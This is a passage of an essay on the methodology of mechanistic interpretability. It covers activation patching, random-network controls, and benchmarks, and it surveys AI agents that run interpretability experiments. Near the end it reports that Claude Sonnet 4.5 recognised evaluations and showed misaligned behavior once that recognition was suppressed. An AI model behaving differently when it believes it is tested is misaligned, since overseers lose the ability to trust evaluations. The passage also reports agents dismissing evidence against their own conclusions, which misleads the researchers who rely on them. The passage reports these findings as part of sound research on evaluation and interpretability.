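The output changes to 5, as the hypothesis predicts. But the network normally computes its output from unit 3, which the patch did not change. The patch moved information from unit 1, which has no effect on the output, into unit 2, which can affect the output but normally stays constant. Swapping each unit separately would reveal the mistake, because only a swap of unit 3 changes the output.

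Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned in 2023 that patching can activate *dormant pathways* like unit 2 and so misrepresent how a network works. They called this an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended patching in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued, among other things, that researchers can still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the network's behavior.

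Both sides can be right, because they want different things from an explanation. In the example, changing the sum of units 1 and 2 controls the output, but it is wrong to conclude that the network computes its output from that sum. Anyone who wants to know which algorithm a network runs needs to rule out such pathways, for instance by checking whether the patched activations resemble any that occur on real inputs.

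*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesized variable. In one task, a mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible linear mappings produced such imitations more easily, but the strictest ones failed to find meaningful representations in some tasks.

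### A dead salmon and a random network

Testing a method on an untrained model, as Sutter and colleagues did, is a negative control. The best-known negative control in brain research dates from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict what was in the photographs.

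The mistake was to run many tests without correcting for their number. If each of 1,000 tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 will come out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats this exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the random network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A correction for the number of tests would probably remove these correlations. But a probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss as luck.

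A stricter test compares the trained network with many randomized copies. The probability of doing this well without training is estimated as:

p = (1 + number of randomized copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of randomized copies)

With 100 randomized copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Probes trained on 1,000 film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the randomized copies at any layer. In a second experiment, probes for parts of speech did better on the trained BERT than on the randomized copies only in the middle layers.

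Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" are usually negative. The probe's success on BERT is therefore not evidence that training created a representation of sentiment, though the comparison doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment.

A third experiment measured how much each part of a small Pythia model contributes to a probe's ability to predict the locations of places from their names. Probes on the model's word embeddings alone already scored an R² of about 0.45. When the later layers had random weights, the score fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. The model therefore builds up its representation of space across layers, but less than the last layer's score alone would suggest.

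*Sparse autoencoders* have the same weakness. Each is a second network that breaks the first network's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most. The paper cites a 2025 study in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. A random network responds differently to different words, so some features will respond mainly to related texts. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the network learned a concept.

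Not every untrained network is a good negative control. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for random networks that happened to compute a logic gate, but a network that computes a gate must do so somehow, even without training. The random Pythia models are a better control because they can't do the task.

### Two pathways that are each enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations can fit. *Underspecification* means the evidence is too limited to choose between them, and it mainly affects probes and other methods that only observe a network. *Overdetermination* means the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behavior alone, and it mainly affects methods that intervene.

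The paper gives a minimal example of the second. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right answers, and so does a circuit with only B. Anyone who prefers simple explanations will choose one of these two circuits, and both are incomplete. Setting one unit to 1 when the input is 0 reveals the problem:

| Explanation | Predicted output with A set to 1 | Predicted output with B set to 1 |
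|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 1 | 1 |

Ablation can mislead researchers here in a different way. If the input is 1, setting only A or only B to 0 changes nothing, because the other unit is still 1. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters.

In this network, B does the same thing whether or not A is there, unlike in *self-repair*, where other components change what they do after an ablation. Tom McGrath and colleagues described self-repair in language models in 2023 and called it the hydra effect. Suppose a component normally adds 4 points to the right answer's score. If later components add 3 more points after it is ablated, the score falls by only 1, and the component looks much less important than it was.

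Researchers can separate the two effects by holding the later components at their original values during the ablation. The score then falls by the full 4 points. The right interventions are harder to find in a large network, because the pathways that back each other up can change with the input.

### Testing only what a hypothesis predicts

Even when the right intervention exists, researchers may not think to try it. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They proposed other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule.

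Someone who guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" might test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and get a yes both times. But the actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order, so every set that fits the guess gets a yes. To discover the mistake, the person has to test a set that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

Only 6 of the 29 people were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 eventually found it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who were right the first time had proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their own guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people who were wrong.

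Psychologists often use this result to illustrate *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. But Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases where you expect a yes is often a good strategy. It fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule, as in Wason's task, but works well when the guess is broader. For example, if the hidden rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and someone guesses "increasing numbers", trying 1, 2, 3 gets a no and refutes the guess. A decreasing set would also get a no, but the guess predicts that answer, so the test wouldn't refute it.

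Labels for parts of a network can be too broad or too narrow. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked an attention head that an earlier paper had labeled a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Because the label was too broad, checking more of the cases where it should apply was enough to reveal the error. The original researchers had studied the head on one type of sentence, and the label may have been accurate there.

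Checking more cases that fit a label won't reveal that the label is too narrow. A feature labeled "cats" may respond to every sentence about cats and also to many other things. Papers often illustrate features with the texts that activate them most, which makes this mistake easy to miss. To catch it, researchers have to look at texts that shouldn't activate the feature if the label is right.

Finding a quantity that many algorithms would produce doesn't show which one a network uses, just as learning that 8, 10, 12 fits a hidden rule doesn't show what the rule is. Darade and Thorat learned more by patching their base-conversion networks, because that test could give evidence against the textbook method, and it did.

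### The same bias in language models

Jhaveri and colleagues gave versions of Wason's task to eleven language models, with up to 45 guesses per game. Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually proposed sets that fitted its current guess. It found the rule in 73% of games, while the weakest model found it in 6%. Models that proposed more sets that contradicted their current guess tended to succeed more often.

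But models can also improve without becoming less biased. When Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of contradicting to fitting sets fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

The researchers also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to give a set that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. The other was to give two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. With the request for two rules, the other five models' average fell from 19% to 13%. All eleven models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

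### AI agents that study networks

This matters for interpretability because AI agents now run such experiments. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that propose hypotheses about a network, test them and check the results.

In one case, the agents studied how a small Pythia model handles other people's beliefs. The prompt might state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Ablating one attention head reduced the model's accuracy on what James believes from 86% to 34%, but the model still answered 71% of questions about the facts correctly. Ablating three other heads reduced its accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised its accuracy on beliefs to 100%. Wang and colleagues call these "belief heads".

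The ablations show that the two kinds of question depend on different heads, but those heads might be doing something simpler. The first might just copy the city from the prompt, while the other three favor what the model learned in training. If so, removing those three would leave a model that repeats the city in the prompt, which would get every belief question right and most factual questions wrong. A prompt that mentions Los Angeles without saying what anyone believes could help separate the explanations.

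Mechanist includes an agent that checks whether a conclusion holds up with other methods, data and models. Such checks can catch flukes, but they can't distinguish belief heads from copying heads if both explanations predict the same result in every check.

Agents can design good controls and still misread them. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to find the feature that best matched a concept, out of 131,072 features in a language model. Claude Opus 5 found one that responded strongly to sentences about cats, but correctly rejected it after seeing that it also responded to "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". When looking for a Portuguese feature, however, Claude Opus 5 chose one that responded more strongly to its English control sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81).

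Another agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. It chose one that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this response as negligible. Tan and colleagues also tested whether boosting a feature made the language model write about the concept. The best agent's features scored 31 out of 100, while features that human experts chose scored 58.

An agent can also reach the right conclusion without needing the evidence. Haklay and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain published circuits, and its explanations often agreed with the human researchers'. But when they asked Claude directly about one well-known circuit, without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific attention heads and what each one does, which it had evidently learned in training.

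The agent's experimental results were mixed with scrambled data to test how much it relied on them. Its accuracy hardly changed until scrambled data made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. So the agent used the results, but its success with moderately scrambled data could come from memory or from patterns that survived the scrambling.

In other fields, agents have noticed evidence against their conclusions and set it aside. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that proposed a chemical structure whose spectrum should have shown a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the real signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and kept the structure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes another that declared a hypothesis refuted because no model scored above 85% on artificial data the agent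 had made. The agent raised the right objection, that the data might be unrealistically hard, but dismissed it for irrelevant reasons, even though an earlier version of the data had produced a score of 100%.

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) looked for where this kind of reasoning fails. They gave seven language models simulated networks of 20 genes, each with one hidden fault. The models could change genes and observe the effects before naming the fault and proposing a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 found a working treatment in all 20 of the medium-difficulty networks, but identified the fault in only 55%. A treatment can work by compensating for a fault elsewhere in the gene network, much as a patch can change a neural network's output through a pathway it doesn't normally use.

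In networks where experiments could separate the real fault from a rival, the models chose an experiment that did so 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choice. They ran so many experiments that 91% of sessions included at least one that could separate the two, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

Gogleva and colleagues then showed the models complete records of past experiments. When the records came with two possible faults and the results expected from each, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, their accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. For the belief heads, the corresponding step is to work out what the model would answer if those heads only copied a city from the prompt.

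## What the cases share and the standards they support

Language models often fail to work out what a rival explanation would predict, and researchers have often skipped this step too. The table compares the nine cases on this and related questions. For people, the second column shows whether their behavior revealed the quantity or strategy, because most of the evidence about them is behavioral.

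| Case | Decodable? | Shown to be used? | Named rival excluded? | Organization of the parts known? | Negative control or independent prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory search and mental rotation | Indirectly, from reaction times | Unclear | Parallel search with unlimited capacity, but not with limited capacity | For a few people, with two-word lists | Predicted signs of the interaction contrast |
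| Children's addition | Yes, from their reports | Probably | Always counting up from the larger number | Partly, when children count aloud | Solution times, as a check on the reports |
| Choices between gambles | Yes, for what people read | Not by looking alone | Pure weighing and the strict heuristic both fit badly | No | Comparison with random looking |
| Modular addition | Yes | Yes | The Clock in Model A, but Model B is disputed | Disputed | Artificial scores from each formula |
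| Permutations | Yes | Yes | Matrix multiplication, for the most part | In about half of the networks | Networks that add modulo 53 |
| Addition in language models | Yes | Yes, for the input numbers | Carrying, on a few prompts in one model | Partly | A helix fitted to shuffled numbers |
| Othello | Yes | Yes | Memorizing whole games | From board to moves, but not from moves to board | Untrained network, impossible boards |
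| Chess and Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Chess: no. Sokoban: arrows that arise separately | Chess: no. Sokoban: mostly | Chess: untrained copy. Sokoban: larger levels |
| Very small and untrained networks | Yes, in many ways | Yes, for many mappings | No | No | Untrained models, which also passed |

In all six network cases, the representation can be decoded and the network has been shown, at least in part, to use it. Ablations had already shown that the modular addition networks depend on their circles and the permutation networks on their matrices, but researchers still had to revise their accounts of how these networks compute their answers.

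Excluding a rival helps more, but only if the list of rivals is good. Sternberg ruled out one kind of parallel search, and Groen and Parkman compared several ways of counting. Both conclusions failed because each set of candidates shared a false assumption. Sternberg considered only searches in which the speed of each comparison didn't depend on the number of digits, and Groen and Parkman considered only models in which children use the same method on every problem.

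The claims that have held up best led to predictions that would probably have failed if the claims were false. Li and colleagues edited the Othello network's internal representation of the board into positions that no legal game can reach, and the network's predicted moves changed to match. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the kernels that they thought extended paths in Sokoban, and the network solved a level 16 times the area of any it had trained on.

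Some of these claims were also modest. The Othello experiments showed that the network uses a representation of the board, but left open how it computes that representation. By contrast, Chughtai and colleagues claimed to know every step of how their network multiplies permutations, but they had traced the multiplication itself only for the sign representation.

These cases are famous disputes rather than a random sample, so the pattern could be misleading. Researchers have also had less time to find flaws in the newer accounts. Psychologists have been testing serial search since 1966, while the explanation of the Sokoban kernels dates from 2025.

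### What full access to a network changes

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares interpretability researchers to a physicist who could see and move every atom. These researchers can record a network's activations exactly, change any of them, and repeat the experiment with the same result.

Studying a network avoids several of the psychologists' problems. A person can solve a problem for the first time only once, and talking while solving it may change the method. A network with fixed weights does the same thing on every run, and recording its activations doesn't change them. Researchers also don't need to rely on averages when they can test every input, as they can with permutations of five cards. If a network searched a list, they could check whether it started on the second item before finishing the first, which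 Sternberg couldn't tell from his students' reaction times.

Researchers can also compare a trained network with an untrained copy, which is an advantage over studying brains because no adult has the usual brain but has never learned anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a complementary check called a *control task*, in which researchers assign random labels to the inputs and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If a probe gets 95% of parts of speech right but also 90% of the random labels, most of its success may come from its own ability to memorize.

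But full access doesn't guarantee understanding. In 2016, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, a chip whose workings engineers already understood. They removed its transistors one at a time and found some that were necessary for only one of three video games. Those transistors did simple, general jobs, such as parts of binary addition, so it would be a mistake to call them the transistors for that game.

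Even with full access to a network, researchers have to choose a level of detail, think of the right rival algorithms, and avoid pushing the network into states that never occur normally. Full access also makes chance matches a bigger problem. A psychologist with a few hundred reaction times can test only a few models, but a researcher with millions of activations can search so many places that something is likely to match.

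### Questions to ask about a finding

Hu and colleagues propose principles that largely overlap with the columns of the table. They distinguish information that can be decoded from information that is used, and causal relevance from causal role. They also ask how a component's role fits with the roles of other components.

Their example of this last question is an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Neural activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would otherwise have had. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. So each half can maintain the plan alone and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one half.

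The Othello network is a good test of the principles, because it has been studied from so many angles:

| Question | Answer for the Othello network |
|---|---|
| How much does the result depend on the measurement? | A lot: a linear probe reads the board well only with the labels "mine" and "yours" |
| Is this the right thing to study? | Single squares work well for editing, but lines of discs may be better for explaining how the board changes |
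| Does the network use the information? | Yes, because editing the board changes the predicted moves |
| What does each component do? | Known for many neurons that detect patterns that make a move legal |
| How do the components fit together? | Fairly clear from board to moves, but not from moves to board |
| What stays the same under other conditions? | Variants of the game largely share one board, but edits fail in some games without flips |

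The answers show clearly where the explanation is incomplete, but the principles don't specify how much evidence is enough to answer yes. They also can't supply missing ideas. The first question would have been a reason to doubt the "black" and "white" labels, but someone still had to think of using "mine" and "yours" instead.

Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to answer every question, and they want researchers to revisit earlier questions as they learn more. This seems right, as long as a paper's conclusion covers only the questions it has answered.

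### Stating the assumptions

In economics, researchers who claim that one thing causes another usually state what must be true for their data to support the claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability papers to do the same. They ask researchers to:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
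4. Test each core assumption, or say what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

Conclusions from activation patching depend on the assumptions that the patch doesn't work through a dormant pathway and that the parts the researchers found are the only ones that matter for the behavior. A large patching effect doesn't establish either assumption.

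Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found that none had a section dedicated to the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a score, such as how well a circuit reproduced the network's behavior, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two. Three more did so partially. The remaining two clearly distinguished the score from the claim, and both were mainly about how interpretability methods can fail.

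They then had two people code a larger set of 30 papers. Neither found a dedicated section in any of them, but this is almost no evidence that the sections were missing, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details and would not have seen a section in the main text. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how the researchers resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

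The first audit is more informative, but it had a single coder, and Lin and Liu picked the papers themselves. They say they aren't estimating how common the problem is, and their proposal doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

In the permutation case, Stander and colleagues' interventions supported their coset algorithm only if networks without that algorithm would respond differently. If they had stated this assumption and tried to test it, they might have discovered, as Wu and colleagues later did, that networks that add modulo 53 respond in much the same way.

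Disclosure would have helped Chughtai and colleagues less. They could have written that only matrix multiplication produces scores that fit the traces and still not have thought of an algorithm that counts cosets. But a reader who knew about cosets would have known which claim to dispute.

### Checking every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a more quantitative standard. Researchers divide the network into consecutive parts and the explanation into the same number of steps. They also need two translations, one that reads the explanation's values from the activations, like a probe, and one that turns those values back into activations. An explanation then has to pass four checks, which the paper calls axioms:

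- **One step, inside.** Read the values before a part of the network and apply the matching step. The result should equal the values read after that part.
- **All steps so far, inside.** Run the explanation from the original input up to that step. The result should again equal the values read from the network.
- **One step, output.** Replace one part of the network with its step. The network's answer should stay the same.
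- **All steps so far, output.** Replace everything up to that point. The answer should still stay the same.

Suppose we hypothesize that a network computes S = a + b and then S + c. On the input (1, 2, 3), researchers should be able to read S = 3 from the activations after the first part. If they remove that part and insert activations that represent 3, the network should still answer 6.

The steps so far need to be checked together because small errors add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, each looks accurate on its own, but the whole explanation could be wrong on half of all inputs.

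Palumbo and colleagues studied a small transformer that decides whether ten conditions can all be true at once. Each condition has a form like "x₁ or not x₃", and the five variables can be set to true or false in 32 ways. The second layer has 34 neurons that seem to test different groups of these 32 assignments. In the simpler of two explanations, each neuron responds if any assignment in its group makes all ten conditions true. The other explanation uses decision trees to allow more complicated combinations.

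| Share of inputs with an error (upper estimate) | Simple explanation | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state of the 34 neurons is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Network's answer changes after the replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple explanation describes the neurons less accurately, but substituting it for them better preserves the network's answers. One strongly active neuron is enough to make the network answer yes, so many mistakes about the others don't affect the answer. Someone who checked only the answers would therefore prefer the less accurate explanation. Interchange-intervention accuracy has the same weakness, because it compares outputs and doesn't directly check intermediate values.

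They also tested the Clock explanation of Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, which passed all four checks with no failures on the test pairs. But the algorithm's intermediate values are continuous, so the researchers had to decide when two of them count as equal. For the step that adds the angles, they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that follows. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, that step failed the inside checks on essentially every input.

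Neither result settles much. Rounding is very strict, because the cosines and sines for five frequencies give ten numbers that must all match. Even the close fit that Nanda and colleagues reported for these waves leaves typical errors of about 0.1 to 0.2, so all ten would rarely match even if the Clock is broadly right. The other rule may be too lenient, because a Pizza network that answers correctly might also pass, since the later steps would lead to the same answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring differences with no later effect makes it harder to validate what happens inside a network. Here, it makes it harder to validate the step that researchers disagree about.

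### Networks with a known algorithm

A standard is easier to trust if it gives the right answer on networks whose algorithms researchers already know. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, makes such networks by converting a short program into the weights of a transformer. But most of the transformer's weights and activations are zero, and each feature has its own space instead of sharing neurons with others, so a method that works there might fail on a network that learned from data.

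In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic. They trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of them from Tracr programs. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and rewarded each network for responding as its circuit would.

Swapping only the parts that belong to the circuit was not enough. Networks trained this way reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, yet parts outside the circuit still affected their answers. For example, suppose the circuit computes 3x + 2, and the network has three units that all hold x. The network outputs three times unit 1, plus 2, plus unit 2, minus unit 3.

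| Run on x = 1 | Output | Circuit's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 5 | 5 |
| Unit 1 from x = 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Unit 2 from x = 4 | 8 | 5 |

Normally, units 2 and 3 cancel, and swapping unit 1 always gives the predicted result. Only swapping a unit that isn't supposed to matter reveals the difference. Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalized their networks whenever such a swap changed the answer. In the final networks, swapping parts outside the circuit or replacing their outputs with averages had little effect. Replacing the outputs with zeros still changed some answers. This could mean that the built-in circuits don't fully explain the networks' answers, although many researchers consider replacement with zeros an unreliable kind of ablation.

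The benchmark can distinguish between methods that had looked equally good. Earlier tests had shown little difference between two automatic ways of finding circuits, one that intervenes on each connection and one that learns which components to keep. On 16 of the new networks, the intervention method was clearly better.

If researchers let a network learn freely, they don't know which algorithm it has learned, but if they force an algorithm on it, the network may differ from the ones they want to understand. More careful training may not remove this dilemma. The weights of InterpBench's networks look much more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's do, but their gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, are unusually small. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. If so, the ranking of methods partly reflects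 how they trained the networks.

Each network also does only one small task, so failure on the benchmark is stronger evidence against a method than success is evidence that the method will work on a language model. Researchers could still misdescribe what a circuit does after locating it correctly.

### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test only whether two networks run the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. Then they check whether a network's representations are closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. They measure closeness by how well weighted sums of one set of activations reproduce the other. If both networks run the same algorithm, the variant and the other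 network should each be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

The test of the similarity score used six hand-built algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. Each algorithm had 100 variants, and networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but only 0.01 when compared with the counting ones, so the score seems to reflect broad similarities as well as exact matches.

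Sun and Toneva also compared language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John in the store, where earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These results agree with the earlier studies but aren't fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which parts they could safely change.

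Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Comparing GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its identification of parts of speech gave a score of 0.48, similar to the score for two different sorting algorithms.

Modular addition would probably be a difficult case. Two networks can both run the Clock but use circles with different frequencies, and a wave of one frequency can't be written as a weighted sum of waves of other frequencies. Unless the variants also used different frequencies, the method would tend to classify the two networks as different. A Clock and a Pizza with the same frequencies could look more alike than these two Clocks, because their embeddings would match. The method compares representations, so it can have the same problem as inferring an algorithm from them.

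### Whether there is one algorithm to find

Researchers who agree on all the results can still disagree about whether they confirm an algorithm, because they want different things from an explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's behavior on a given set of inputs has one true explanation. In their view, a network performs a definite computation, and if it has learned something general, that computation has a structure researchers can discover. They judge an explanation's faithfulness by how closely its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, not just by whether its outputs are correct. By this standard, the decision trees explain the 34 neurons better than the simple rule does, even though the simple rule damages the answers less.

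Only the network's whole calculation is sure to match perfectly, so it is hard to say how closely a hypothesized algorithm has to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on how much precision someone needs. A safety guarantee requires more precision than rough monitoring. So even if there is only one computation, people with different purposes can reasonably summarize it in different ways.

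Others think it is enough that interventions on the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. If an algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, it correctly predicts the effect of every change to its variables, and it is hard to say what else there is to know at that level. People with this view would accept an algorithm that predicts the results of swaps almost perfectly, including swaps of several variables at once.

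The untrained Pythia models and the networks with extra units show that this test needs two restrictions. The mapping must be too simple to do the task itself, and researchers must also swap the parts that the algorithm treats as irrelevant. These restrictions make the test much stronger, but a mapping can still use a dormant pathway, and researchers don't yet have a principled way to decide which mappings are simple enough.

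A third position is that several descriptions can be right at different levels. Sun and Toneva build this into their definitions by making every interpretation depend on a chosen level of abstraction. Marr's cash register adds, and at a finer level it carries digits. McCracken and colleagues' scheme can likewise be true of both a Clock and a Pizza. Confirming such a description would require showing that it makes correct predictions at its own level and that the finer description is one way of carrying it out.

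This doesn't make every description acceptable. The permutation networks' scores behave roughly like traces of matrices, but it doesn't follow that the neurons multiply those matrices. Two descriptions that give different values for the same intermediate step can't both be right.

Many researchers care less about confirming a hypothesized algorithm than about whether an explanation helps them predict or control a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this approach pragmatic interpretability, in contrast to the ambitious goal of complete understanding. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted it in 2025, after concluding that near-complete reverse engineering was still far off. The team now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress toward making advanced AI safe.

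The best argument for testing on a task is that the result can show researchers they are wrong. One team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, partly by measuring how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. The team learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not.

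The team's main example of a success comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behavior was 0%, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. They subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The result is useful even if the direction isn't exactly how Claude represents being tested. Researchers still need to check that the rate rose because the subtraction removed the recognition and not for some other reason, which they can do by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size.

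Prediction also becomes a demanding standard when the inputs are new. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for the doctor. One neuron leads the model to choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be detecting doctors or men. Both readings predict the same translations for familiar sentences, but only the first implies that the model infers gender from a profession.

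Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would show whether the neuron detects gender or occupation. Even someone who only wants to predict the model's behavior has to find this out, at least if the predictions must hold for people unlike those in the training data.
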